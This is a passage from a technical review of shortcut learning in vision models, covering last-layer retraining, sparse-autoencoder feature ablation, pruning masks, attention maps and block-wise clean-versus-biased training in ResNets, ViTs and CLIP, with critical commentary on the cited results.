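3. Retrain that layer on a small dataset without the spurious correlation, for example one with equal numbers from each group.

The next table gives Le and colleagues' results. The score is the average over the neurons in use. The ViT's starting accuracy on Waterbirds differs by one point from the figure in the earlier table because the paper gives both.

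| Model and data | Worst-group accuracy, % | Classifier weights set to zero | Average spurious score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, skin images | 37 → 71 | 80% | 0.40 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 46 → 82 | 52% | 0.45 → 0.42 |
| ViT-B/16, skin images | 16 → 76 | 89% | 0.23 → 0.26 |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 66 → 86 | 37% | 0.14 → 0.14 |

DFR leaves the neurons untouched, so it can't change any neuron's score. The average score can change only if the classifier drops some neurons. Since the average barely moved, DFR evidently did not favor dropping neurons with high scores.

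A small invented example shows how a classifier can keep a spurious neuron and still ignore the shortcut. Let $c$ be the evidence of malignancy in the lesion, and let $a$ be 1 if the picture contains a patch and 0 otherwise. One neuron mixes the two, $z_1 = c - a$, and another responds only to the patch, $z_2 = a$. The classifier answers "malignant" if

$$w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 > 0.$$

With weights $(1, 0)$, the total is $c - a$. A malignant lesion with $c = 0.6$ gets $+0.6$ without a patch but $-0.4$ with one, so the patch causes an error. With weights $(1, 1)$, the total is $c$, and the patch no longer affects it. The second neuron is purely spurious, but deleting it would bring the error back, because the corrected classifier uses it to cancel the patch signal in the first neuron.

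Similarly, DFR can change how a network uses the patch without removing it from the activations. Le and colleagues conclude that DFR does not truly eliminate the learned spurious correlations. This is certainly true of the frozen layers. Their average score can't measure how much the new classifier still depends on the patch, because it leaves out the size and sign of the weights. A better test would compare the classifier's predictions for the same lesion with and without a patch.

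The skin results may also be flawed, because the classifier may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones. In the 2023 experiment with ResNet-50, the patches on malignant lesions were all pasted in, while those on benign lesions were real, and the retraining data had the same difference. After DFR, accuracy was higher with a patch than without one in both classes (98.6% against 85.8% for malignant lesions and 95.8% against 77.7% for benign ones), which a rule that associates patches with one class can't explain. The same flaw could have inflated the ViT's gain from 16% to 76%, though it would not affect Waterbirds, where every picture is a collage.

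DFR also depends on which features reach the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) argues that networks sometimes discard important attributes in earlier layers. It reports better worst-group accuracy after retraining a classifier on features selected from all layers.

Deletion can work well if the deleted units are less mixed than neurons. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 and switched off the 1% of its features most strongly correlated with the patch. Worst-group accuracy on skin images rose from 33.5% to about 75%, with the classifier unchanged. The result was nearly the same when they chose the features using only 25 benign images with a patch and 25 without. Since all 50 images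 were benign, the features couldn't have been chosen for a correlation with malignancy.

This contrasts sharply with the three-point gain from deleting neurons, although the network and selection rule were also different. Ahsan and colleagues report no control with random features and did not test a ViT.

### Subnetworks in a ResNet-18

A shortcut may also depend on connections throughout the network, which a test of the last layer would miss. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), for example, looks for unusual neurons after the third of four residual blocks in a ResNet-50 trained on skin images. Pruning methods search more widely by learning which weights to keep. *Training Debiased Subnetworks With Contrastive Weight Pruning* (Park, 2023) proposed one such method, and *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) proposed another, PruSC.

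PruSC needs no labels for the spurious feature. It first groups the training images by their activations in the last hidden layer, where clusters tend to follow spurious features. It then freezes the weights $W$ and trains a mask $m$ of ones and zeros, so that the network's weights become $W' = W \odot m$. The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha \sum_i \pi_i + \beta L_{\text{con}},$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the classification error and $\pi_i$ controls how likely the mask is to keep weight $i$. The last term, $L_{\text{con}}$, pulls together images of the same class from different clusters and pushes apart images from the same cluster. Finally, PruSC fine-tunes the remaining weights on a balanced sample drawn from the clusters.

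On skin images, PruSC raised ResNet-18's worst-group accuracy from 37% to 73% and, unlike DFR, lowered the average spurious score, from 0.40 to 0.18. It removed 48% of the network. Le and colleagues take their results as evidence that a trained network contains a subnetwork that uses only core features. An experiment on hair colour in CelebA, where gender is the spurious feature, shows how much the fine-tuning contributes:

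| Procedure, ResNet-18 | Worst-group accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Original network | 48.5 |
| Mask only | 43.7 |
| Fine-tuning only | 78.9 |
| Mask trained without $L_{\text{con}}$, then fine-tuning | 41.8 |
| Mask trained with $L_{\text{con}}$, then fine-tuning | 89.6 |

The mask helped only when combined with fine-tuning, so the original network did not contain a ready-to-use robust network.

In the 2025 paper, Le and colleagues used masks to look for the weights that handle a particular group. They froze a ResNet-18 trained on all the skin images and trained a mask on data that left out one group. Accuracy in percent was as follows:

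| Group left out | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 92 | 99 | 57 | 37 |
| Benign, patch | 93 | 93 | 49 | 45 |
| Benign, no patch | 18 | 99 | 87 | 62 |

Leaving out the benign pictures with a patch reduced the patch's effect on malignant lesions from a 20-point drop in accuracy to a four-point drop. But accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch also fell, from 57% to 49%. Le and colleagues infer that the removed weights carried information about both malignancy and patches. Class balance can't explain the fall, because leaving out these pictures raised the malignant share of the data from 12% to 20%. General damage from pruning might explain it, and pruning with a random mask of the same size would test this.

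The other mask is harder to interpret. Le and colleagues take the drop from 92% to 18% as evidence that the network has a separate component for benign lesions. But in the data used to train that mask, every benign picture has a patch and no malignant one does. The mask could have learned from this that a lesion without a patch is malignant, which would also produce the drop. What a mask removes depends on its training data as well as on how the original network was organised.

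Le and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on a ViT, citing the lack of an equivalent technique, so they leave open whether ViTs contain separable components for the patch. However, the formula for $W'$ does not require a convolutional network, and a mask could cover the attention and MLP weights in the same way.

### Attention maps in layers 8 and 9

For the ViT, Le and colleagues used attention maps instead. They chose one token on a lesion and one on a coloured patch, and plotted the attention weights between each token and the rest of the image in all 12 layers. The token on the coloured patch had its strongest links to other tokens on the patch. Most layers linked the lesion token to skin or lesion, but layers 8 and 9, counted from 0 (relative depth 0.75 and 0.83), also linked it strongly to the coloured patch. In layer 9, four of the 12 heads focused on the patch.

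Le and colleagues conclude that the ViT encodes core and spurious features jointly. The attention maps illustrate how this could happen, but Le and colleagues did not remove the four heads or block the links, so the maps can't show whether the diagnosis depends on them. They also describe the direction of attention inconsistently, in the text as what the chosen token gathers and in the figure as what other tokens gather from it. Attention in either direction would mix lesion and patch, but neither description shows what the class token collects.

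A layer can have separate features even if it shows attention from a lesion to a patch. In another ViT, Kim and colleagues ablated shortcut features at the same depth as layer 9 here, including features for the label on a hard disc and the tennis court around a racket.

Attention maps from another ViT-B/16 look quite different. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, multiplied the attention weights of successive layers and found that tokens all over a Waterbirds picture attended most to the bird's beak, claws and feathers, even for a waterbird on land. When they prevented patch tokens from attending to distant ones at test time, worst-group accuracy fell steadily as the permitted distance shrank. Long-range attention may therefore help a ViT use the bird to classify the picture. But the network had never trained with this restriction, so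 unfamiliar activations could account for some of the drop in accuracy.

Removing the spurious region from the input avoids the mixing problem. In *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025) group images by a ViT-B/16's final activations and find the tokens typical of the group that has the shortcut. They compare tokens by their *keys*, the vectors attention uses to decide how much weight each token gets, taken from the last block (relative depth 1.00). In new images, they delete tokens whose keys are similar to those of the typical tokens before the first layer, then retrain the last layer on images treated this way. They report higher worst-group and average accuracy. The method relies on the shortcut being recognisable in the last block, but deleting tokens at the input affects every layer, so it can't show which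 layers used the shortcut.

### Are vision transformers more robust than ResNets?

In an early study, Ghosal and colleagues found that the answer to this question depended on pretraining. They fine-tuned vision transformers and BiT models (ResNets designed for large-scale pretraining) on Waterbirds. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for three sizes of each model, from largest to smallest.

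| Pretraining data | Vision transformers | ResNets |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k, 12.8 million images | 89.3, 85.5, 71.7 | 80.5, 77.5, 75.1 |
| ImageNet-1k, 1.3 million images | 44.6, 46.7, 41.8 | 60.3, 64.9, 63.5 |

With the larger dataset, the two bigger transformers did better than every ResNet, although the largest ResNet has more than twice as many parameters as the largest transformer. With the smaller dataset, every transformer did worse than every ResNet. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the transformers in the second row are DeiT models, whose pretraining also used different image augmentation.

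Ghosal and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage to learning more from the few exceptions in the training data. When they removed 90% of the waterbirds on land, the small ResNet's worst-group accuracy fell almost to chance, while a small transformer's fell less. The advantage was smaller when they showed each bird once on water and once on land, and counted how often a model that was right about one picture gave the same answer for the other. The best transformer did so for 93.9% of pairs and the best ResNet for 92.9%. The 11,788 pairs cover the whole bird collection, including the training set, which makes high consistency easier to achieve.

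Le and colleagues' newer results don't support a ranking by architecture. All their networks used the smaller pretraining dataset, yet on Waterbirds ViT-B/16 and DeiT scored between ResNet-50 and ResNeXt. DeiT reached 66%, about 20 points more than in Ghosal and colleagues' experiment. On skin images both transformers did worse than all three ResNets, but the figures vary greatly with the setup. ResNet-50's accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch was 65% in Le and colleagues' 2023 paper, 34% in their 2024 paper and 22% in their 2025 paper. Given that spread, the six-point gap between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 in the 2025 paper is weak evidence that transformers are more prone to shortcuts. Overall accuracy also doesn't show where each architecture learns the shortcut. Tsoy and Konstantinov test this by retraining one block at a time.

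## Training each block on clean or biased data

Tsoy and Konstantinov trained small image classifiers in which some layers learned from biased images and the others from clean ones, then counted errors on clean test images. No single block of layers accounted for all the errors that the biased data added in any of their four architectures. Which blocks mattered most depended on the shortcut. In a small vision transformer, clean data in the first half of the network prevented most of the errors from a watermark, but preventing most of the errors from gender also required clean data in the last transformer layers.

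### Two networks trained in parallel

The experiment needs two versions of the same training set. In the clean version, the spurious feature is present but doesn't predict the label; for example, every bird gets a random background. In the biased version, nearly every bird gets the background that matches its label. Tsoy and Konstantinov divide a network into blocks, choose which blocks the two networks will share, and train as follows:

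1. Start both networks from the same weights.
2. Draw a batch of clean images and make a biased version of the same batch.
3. Update every block of the first network on the clean batch.
4. Update only the unshared blocks of the second network on the biased batch.
5. Copy the shared blocks from the first network into the second, then return to step 2.

The second network's shared blocks learn only from clean images, and its other blocks learn only from biased ones. Swapping the two kinds of data reverses this.

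The networks train side by side so that only the data differ. Retraining some blocks of a finished network would give those blocks extra training and let them adjust to neighbouring blocks that no longer change. Either difference could alter the error rate.

### Encoding and forgetting

Divide a network into a front part and the rest. Let $E_{cb}$ be its error rate on clean test images when the front learned from clean data and the rest from biased data, and define $E_{bc}$, $E_{cc}$ and $E_{bb}$ in the same way. The error that the shortcut adds is $E_{bb}-E_{cc}$, and it splits in two ways:

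$$E_{bb}-E_{cc} = (E_{bb}-E_{cb}) + (E_{cb}-E_{cc}),$$

$$E_{bb}-E_{cc} = (E_{bb}-E_{bc}) + (E_{bc}-E_{cc}).$$

$E_{bb}-E_{cb}$ is the error that a clean front prevents when the rest of the network is trained on biased data. Tsoy and Konstantinov call this the front's contribution to *spurious feature encoding*, because a biased front makes the spurious feature easier for later layers to use. $E_{bc}-E_{cc}$ is the error that a biased front causes even when the rest is trained on clean data, where using the shortcut doesn't help. They call this the front's contribution to *core feature forgetting*.

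To get a figure for each block, the researchers move the boundary back one block at a time. With $\mathrm{enc}_{0:i}$ for the encoding contribution of the first $i$ blocks, the share of block $i$, counted from 0, is

$$\frac{\mathrm{enc}_{0:i+1}-\mathrm{enc}_{0:i}}{E_{bb}-E_{cc}}.$$

The forgetting shares use the same formula with forgetting in place of encoding. Each set of shares adds up to 100%, apart from noise between training runs.

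### Four small networks and three shortcuts

The four architectures were DeiT-Ti, the smallest DeiT, and three convolutional networks: ResNet-18, the older VGG-11 and the newer ConvNeXt-T. The researchers divided each into six blocks, with the first convolutional layer as block 0 and the final linear classifier as block 5. In DeiT-Ti, block 0 turns patches into tokens, and blocks 1 to 4 contain three transformer layers each:

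| DeiT-Ti block | Transformer layers, counted from 1 | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–3 | 0.08–0.25 |
| 2 | 4–6 | 0.33–0.50 |
| 3 | 7–9 | 0.58–0.75 |
| 4 | 10–12 | 0.83–1.00 |

The first shortcut was a watermark. The researchers blended a handwritten digit into the upper-left corner of photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and matched the digit to the class. The second was the background in Waterbirds. The third was gender in CelebA, where the network had to recognise blond hair and nearly all the blond people in the biased data were women.

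They made the bias "common" by replacing 127 of every 128 clean images with biased ones, or "rare" by replacing 15 of every 16. Even the rare setting is strongly biased. If half the random backgrounds match the bird, about 97% of birds in that setting appear on their usual background, slightly more than in the standard Waterbirds set.

The next table gives percentage error rates on clean test images for networks trained entirely on clean data and entirely on biased data. The networks started from ImageNet weights, the bias was common, and the watermark was the stronger of two versions. The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, was AdamW. All figures are averages over five runs.

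| | DeiT-Ti | ResNet-18 | VGG-11 | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks | 3.4 → 17.5 | 4.3 → 25.3 | 7.2 → 52.4 | 1.9 → 11.6 |
| Waterbirds | 2.0 → 19.9 | 2.1 → 18.2 | 2.5 → 25.3 | 0.8 → 10.9 |
| CelebA | 5.8 → 20.4 | 5.9 → 19.4 | 6.0 → 21.3 | 5.8 → 20.8 |

These error rates are for the whole test set, not the worst group. If about half the test birds appear on the wrong background and account for nearly all the errors, DeiT-Ti misclassifies close to 40% of those birds.

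### A worked case: DeiT-Ti and the watermark

The watermark raised DeiT-Ti's error rate by 14.1 points, from 3.4% to 17.5%. Block 1's encoding share was 40.3%, or about 5.7 of those points. The table converts the published shares into approximate error rates as the boundary moves through the network.

| Blocks in the front | Error with a clean front and biased rest, % | Error with a biased front and clean rest, % |
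|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 3.4 |
| 0 | 17.3 | 3.5 |
| 0–1 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| 0–2 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| 0–3 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 0–4 | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| All | 17.5 if biased, 3.4 if clean | 17.5 if biased, 3.4 if clean |

The middle column shows encoding. Training blocks 0 to 2 (up to relative depth 0.50) on clean data prevented about 80% of the added error, even though every later layer was trained on biased images.

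The last column measures forgetting. When blocks 0 to 4 were trained on biased images and only the classifier was trained on clean ones, the error rate was about 6.2%. A linear classifier could not have done so well unless those blocks still carried most of the information about the objects.

A separate test shows that training the blocks before the classifier on clean data stops the watermark from reaching it in a usable form. On test images where the watermark always matches the class, the fully biased DeiT-Ti had an error rate of 0.3%. A network with five clean blocks and a classifier trained on biased data had an error rate of 3.4%, the same as the fully clean network, so its classifier gained nothing from the watermark. With only blocks 0 to 2 clean, the error rate was 1.3%, so the later blocks could still partly use the watermark.

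"Clean" blocks lack the bias, but they may also have learned to filter out the digits, because they trained on pictures with random digits in the corner. Part of the measured encoding may therefore be the loss of this filter.

### No single block is responsible

The researchers also kept one block clean while all the others learned from biased data. For DeiT-Ti and the watermark, keeping block 1 clean prevented 33.5% of the added error, compared with 42.9% for block 2, 48.8% for block 3 and 25.4% for block 4. Keeping block 0 or block 5 clean prevented almost none of it. The six shares sum to about 151%. In the reverse experiment, one biased block in an otherwise clean network added at most 1.0% of the error, and the six forgetting shares sum to about 3%.

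To see how both sums can occur, suppose a shortcut needs two blocks, one to carry the watermark forward and one to turn it into an answer. Keeping either block clean prevents all the added error, so each has an encoding share of 100% and the shares sum to 200%. Biasing only one block adds no error, so the forgetting shares sum to 0%. Encoding, measured one block at a time, reflects whether a block is necessary for the shortcut, while forgetting reflects whether it is sufficient.

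The next table adds up the single-block shares for all the networks, in percent.

| | DeiT-Ti | ResNet-18 | VGG-11 | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, watermarks | 151 | 144 | 108 | 136 |
| Encoding, Waterbirds | 100 | 103 | 131 | 143 |
| Encoding, CelebA | 15 | 0 | −60 | 12 |
| Forgetting, watermarks | 3 | 11 | 21 | 3 |
| Forgetting, Waterbirds | 5 | 24 | 10 | 8 |
| Forgetting, CelebA | 2 | 27 | 11 | 1 |

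The blocks of DeiT-Ti do not contribute independently on Waterbirds. If they did, the encoding and forgetting sums would both be 100%, but the encoding sum is 100% and the forgetting sum is 5%.

On CelebA, unlike on the other two datasets, keeping any one block of DeiT-Ti clean prevented at most 6.6% of the added error. The other blocks could evidently learn to use gender without that block. Similar compensation can hide the effect of removing an attention head from a trained model.

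VGG-11 even got worse when only block 4 was trained on clean data, with an error rate of 32.5% instead of 21.3% on CelebA. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that the clean block 4 was poorly suited to passing on the spurious feature, so the other blocks got it through by mixing it with core features, which damaged the core features. They don't test this explanation, but the result is a reason not to treat a block's share as a fixed amount of shortcut stored there.

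### Differences between architectures and shortcuts

The table below gives the results as the boundary moves from front to back. All figures are percentage shares, and the last column is the classifier's share of forgetting.

| Shortcut | Model | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Forgetting, block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | DeiT-Ti | 1.1 | **40.3** | 39.5 | 15.1 | 4.3 | 0.1 | 80.6 |
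| | ResNet-18 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | **45.6** | 15.7 | 0.1 | 76.1 |
| | VGG-11 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 17.8 | **72.3** | 9.1 | 0.0 | 75.7 |
| | ConvNeXt-T | −1.8 | 6.7 | 24.6 | **67.6** | 3.3 | −0.1 | 80.7 |
| Background | DeiT-Ti | 1.2 | 19.1 | **30.3** | 24.6 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 68.6 |
| | ResNet-18 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 | **35.4** | 0.4 | 67.0 |
| | VGG-11 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 18.9 | **51.6** | 14.9 | 0.6 | 67.3 |
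| | ConvNeXt-T | 7.2 | 2.6 | 15.0 | **62.4** | 13.0 | 0.2 | 79.8 |
| Gender | DeiT-Ti | 2.0 | 5.1 | 8.7 | 18.5 | **58.9** | 7.2 | 84.7 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.7 | −3.2 | 9.2 | 23.0 | **64.5** | 6.2 | 80.2 |
| | VGG-11 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 27.7 | **60.0** | 0.1 | 66.9 |
| | ConvNeXt-T | −0.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 18.1 | **59.4** | 17.5 | 87.9 |

DeiT-Ti encoded the watermark mostly in blocks 1 and 2, while the convolutional networks did so mostly in block 3. One plausible reason is that a transformer's first layer can connect a patch in the corner with any other patch. Convolutional layers combine neighbouring pixels, so it takes several layers to cover a whole digit.

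The background was more spread out in DeiT-Ti, with 19% to 30% in each of the four transformer blocks. All four architectures encoded gender mainly in block 4. For DeiT-Ti, this means that training blocks 4 and 5 on biased data, on top of four clean blocks, still produced about two thirds of the error that gender added. Recognising blond hair requires features of the head and face, which may leave enough information about gender for later layers to use even after clean training.

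Other work also suggests that simple shortcuts appear in earlier layers. Boland et al. (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, used *prediction depth* to look for the layers where shortcuts appear in medical image models. Prediction depth is the layer from which a simple classifier on the activations gives the same answer as the full network. They report that the depth at which a shortcut appears correlates with its visual complexity and with how much the model relies on it.

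A shortcut's effect may depend on which classes it affects as well as on its appearance. In *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features* (2025), an earlier workshop paper on convolutional networks, Tsoy and Konstantinov added patches to CIFAR images. The patches affected deeper layers more when they were on every image of a class rather than only some, and when they were tied to one class.

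### The order of counting

The location of the peak partly depends on where the count begins. When blocks were counted from the front, block 3 of DeiT-Ti had only 15.1% of the encoding for watermarks, but when it was the only clean block, it prevented 48.8% of the added error, more than any other single block. If blocks 1 and 2 are clean, little error remains for block 3 to prevent. When several blocks could each prevent the same error, counting from the front attributes the reduction to the earliest. Measuring direct effects tends to attribute more to late layers, so the two methods can give different results for the same network.

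The forgetting shares are effectively counted in the opposite order, starting from the classifier. The classifier's share is the error that disappears when only the classifier learns from clean data, and block 4's share is the further error that disappears when block 4 also learns from clean data. In the invented example with two necessary blocks, this method assigns all the encoding to the first block and all the forgetting to the second, although neither block has lost a core feature.

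Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that a network first encodes spurious features and then, in deeper layers, forgets core features. The order of counting could produce much of that pattern. The encoding results are still informative because they differ so much between watermarks and gender, even though the order of counting is the same for both.

The outcome also depends on which part adapts to the other. Two of the DeiT-Ti experiments with watermarks combined biased blocks 0 to 4 with a clean classifier. When the classifier came from the clean network and the blocks learned to work with it, nearly all of the shortcut's effect remained and the error rate was about 17.5%. When the blocks came from the biased network and the classifier learned to work with them, most of the effect disappeared and the error rate was about 6.2%.

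### How much do networks really forget?

The classifier accounts for 67% to 88% of the forgetting in the table, and the earlier blocks account for the remaining 12% to 33%, most of it in block 4. Because a linear classifier only assigns weights to the features it receives, the classifier's large share shows that core features still reach it and that biased training gave them the wrong weights. This agrees with the success of retraining only the last layer.

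Linear probes can test more directly whether a network has lost a feature. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated pictures with ten possible shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on tasks where one feature determined the label, then applied probes to the upper layers. Compared with an untrained network, probe accuracy rose or stayed at the maximum for the feature that determined the label, and fell but remained above chance for the irrelevant features. This fits the explanation that clean training filters out a random watermark, although these networks suppressed irrelevant features only partly.

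Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on data in which two features predicted the label equally well. The networks consistently favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. Before training, colour was also the easiest of the three for a probe to read, and texture the hardest. When colour and shape both predicted the label, shape was sometimes harder to read from AlexNet after training than before. If shape were the core feature and colour the shortcut, this would count as real forgetting of the core feature.

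These probes don't measure how many errors this forgetting causes. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's networks, most of the damage was reversible at the last layer.

### Dataset, optimiser and pretraining

Tsoy and Konstantinov also calculated how much of the variation in the shares each part of the set-up explains. The table gives the percentages for single factors.

| | Dataset | Frequency of bias | Architecture | Optimiser |
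|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, fine-tuned | 45.7 | 0.4 | 26.3 | 3.3 |
| Forgetting, fine-tuned | 14.7 | 21.0 | 9.1 | 33.5 |
| Encoding, trained from scratch | 40.7 | 0.4 | 23.1 | 0.6 |
| Forgetting, trained from scratch | 18.8 | 4.6 | 13.7 | 2.1 |

For fine-tuned networks, the paper gives two different pairs of figures for the combined effects. In its introduction, dataset and architecture together explain 87.0% of the variation in encoding, and frequency and optimiser together explain 62.3% of the variation in forgetting. In its results section, the figures are 83.8% and 57.0%. The November 2025 revision still contains both pairs. The individual effects add up to 72.0% and 54.5%, so the combined figures probably include interactions, but the table doesn't show which pair is right. The ranking of the factors is the same either way.

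The optimiser mattered for forgetting only in fine-tuned networks. In DeiT-Ti with common watermarks, the classifier's share was 80.6% with AdamW and 84.5% with SGD, a simpler optimiser. With rare watermarks, it was 63.7% with AdamW and 71.6% with SGD. The two optimisers also used different learning rates and weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero), so the differences may not come from the optimisers themselves.

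Pretraining changed where DeiT-Ti encoded the watermark. For strong watermarks, block 0 had 1.1% of the encoding after pretraining and 23.7% when the researchers trained the model from scratch. For faint watermarks, it had 75.3% when trained from scratch. A pretrained first layer probably needs little change during fine-tuning. VGG-11 moved in the opposite direction, with block 4's share rising from 9.1% to 51.9%. So architecture alone doesn't determine how deep a network encodes a shortcut, even for the same images.

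### Remedies for particular layers

If the shares describe real differences between blocks, they should help predict which blocks to treat. Tsoy and Konstantinov retrained DeiT-Ti, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 on biased data, multiplying or dividing the learning rate by three, or the weight decay by ten, in one block or two neighbouring blocks. In another experiment, they trained the whole network briefly and then froze all blocks except one. For each kind of change, they fitted a regression to predict the improvement on clean images from the encoding and forgetting shares.

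| Change | $F$-statistic for the shares | Variation explained by the regression | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | 5.04 | 36% | 99 |
| Lower learning rate | 8.76 | 54% | 99 |
| Higher weight decay | 0.66 | 7% | 99 |
| Lower weight decay | 0.44 | 5% | 99 |
| Freezing all blocks but one | 4.07 | 32% | 54 |

The shares were statistically significant predictors for changes in learning rate and for freezing, but not for weight decay. The predicted benefits are small. For block 1 of DeiT-Ti with watermarks, the published coefficients imply that dividing the learning rate by three would remove about 4% of the added error, or half a point. Tripling it would increase that error by about 11%.

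The 99 runs are also weaker evidence than 99 independent runs would be, because they come from only nine combinations of network and dataset, and runs within a combination are not independent. Tsoy and Konstantinov don't report how well the regression predicts a combination it wasn't fitted to. Calculating the shares also requires clean data, and anyone who has enough for that could train the network on it instead.

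A small clean dataset is more realistic, and *surgical fine-tuning* is designed for that case. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) updated one block of a trained network on a small dataset from the new setting and froze the rest. The best block to update depended on what had changed. For blurred or otherwise corrupted images it was the first block, and updating only that block beat updating the whole network by almost 3 points on corrupted CIFAR-10. When the classes stayed the same but contained new kinds of objects, a middle block was best. For Waterbirds and CelebA, where the new data had equal numbers from each group, the last layer of a ResNet-50 was best.

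Lee and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-layer network,

$$f(x) = v^{\top}\phi(Bx),$$

where $B$ is the first layer, $\phi$ a simple nonlinear function and $v$ the last layer. If only the inputs change, a new $B$ can undo the change while $v$ keeps what it learned. If only the relation between features and labels changes, a new $v$ is enough. Updating everything on a few examples can overwrite parts that were already right. They note that freezing loses its advantage when data are plentiful.

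The best layer to repair can differ from the layer that picked up the shortcut. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that all of their networks encoded the background before the last layer, yet retraining the last layer fixes most of the errors. They argue that methods that change learning rates or freeze layers should depend on the dataset and the architecture. Their results support this for preventing a shortcut during training. But when a trained network was repaired with clean data, the last layer had the largest share in every case in the main table.

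### From small classifiers to CLIP

Blocks with the same number are not equivalent across architectures, which limits comparisons. The four main blocks of DeiT-Ti have equal numbers of weights, while block 4 of ResNet-18 holds about three quarters of that network's weights and so has more capacity to learn anything, including a shortcut. A late peak in ResNet-18 and an earlier one in DeiT-Ti might partly reflect how the researchers divided the networks.

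The blocks are also too coarse to show which attention layers, MLPs or heads respond to the watermark. The share for block 2 of DeiT-Ti, for example, covers three attention layers and three MLPs. DeiT-Ti has fewer than 6 million weights, compared with about 86 million in a Base-size model, and Tsoy and Konstantinov did not test whether the pattern holds in larger models.

They also didn't test any contrastive image-text models. The closest work is surgical fine-tuning, which Lee and colleagues applied to the image encoder of a CLIP ViT-B/16. The table gives accuracy in percent on tissue images from a new hospital (Camelyon17) and on satellite images from later years and other regions (FMoW).

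| Part updated | Approximate relative depth | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| Everything | 0–1.00 | 92.3 | 38.9 |
| Patch embedding | 0 | 95.6 | 36.0 |
| First three attention layers | 0.1–0.25 | 92.5 | 39.8 |
| Last three attention layers | 0.8–1.00 | 87.5 | 44.9 |
| Final classifier | After 1.00 | 90.1 | 36.9 |

Different parts of CLIP were best for the two tasks, and the final classifier was best for neither. The tasks involve new hospitals and regions rather than a known spurious feature, so the results show where CLIP can adapt but not where it encodes a shortcut.

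Researchers could apply the parallel training method to CLIP by fine-tuning its image encoder on clean and biased versions of Waterbirds. This would show which blocks learn the shortcut during fine-tuning. But CLIP already relies on backgrounds before fine-tuning, and finding the source of that reliance would require a clean version of its original training data.

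## A head that attends to labels on chest X-rays

A head can attend strongly to something that the classifier doesn't use. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found a head in a ViT-B/16 that often attends to the top-left corner of chest X-rays, where hospitals may print patient or facility labels. Removing this head from a fine-tuned classifier changed few diagnoses, and diagnoses were no more likely to change for X-rays where the head attended to the corner than for the rest. They conclude that other components also carry the label. But a classifier that ignores the label would give the same result, and they didn't run an experiment that could distinguish the two explanations.

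### Scanning 144 heads

Muhumuza and Kalenzi used a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of ordinary images, and ran it on 200 X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection. For each of its 144 heads, they took the attention weights $a_1,\dots,a_{196}$ from the class token to the patches and computed four measures:

- The entropy, $H=-\sum_i a_i \log a_i$, is low if the head concentrates on a few patches. Equal attention to all 196 patches gives 5.28.
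- The mean attention distance is the average distance between the patches the head attends to.
- The maximum single-patch attention is the largest weight on any one patch.
- The corner/lung ratio is the mean weight on the top-left 3 × 3 patches divided by the mean weight on the central 6 × 6 patches. An X-ray counts as affected if this ratio is above 2.

Attention was nearly even in layers 1 to 6 (counting from 1; relative depth 0.08 to 0.50), with average entropies of 5.0 to 5.2. Three heads in layers 7 to 9 (0.58 to 0.75) had entropies below 3.0, which is about the entropy of attention divided equally among 20 patches. One of them, head 10 in layer 8 (L8H10, relative depth 0.67), put a weight of 0.346 on a single patch. The highest weight for any other head was 0.124.

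The value of 0.346 is probably not typical of L8H10. The paper reports it for the first X-ray examined, which has "D CLINO" printed in the corner, and later says the head gives 34.6% of its attention to labels in 62% of images. But the average weight on a corner patch in affected X-rays was 0.0164, so the nine corner patches together received about 15% of the attention, compared with 4.6% if it were spread equally over the image.

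The next table gives the results for L8H10 on two collections of 200 X-rays and for the most similar heads in two other networks.

| Network and X-rays | Head | Relative depth | Affected X-rays, % | Mean ratio, affected | Mean ratio, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, COVID-19 | L8H10 | 0.67 | 62 | 57.5 | 0.77 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH ChestX-ray14 | L8H10 | 0.67 | 79 | 34.9 | 0.92 |
| DeiT-Base, COVID-19 | L9H2 | 0.75 | 88 | 11.8 | 1.11 |
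| ViT-L/16, COVID-19 | L8H8 | 0.33 | 80 | 16.2 | 0.53 |

Muhumuza and Kalenzi report that the ratios of affected and other X-rays differ significantly and don't overlap. They used the ratio to form the groups, so this result was guaranteed. They also call such heads a universal property of vision transformers, but three networks are weak evidence for that, and even in these three the heads are at quite different depths.

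### Text or contrast?

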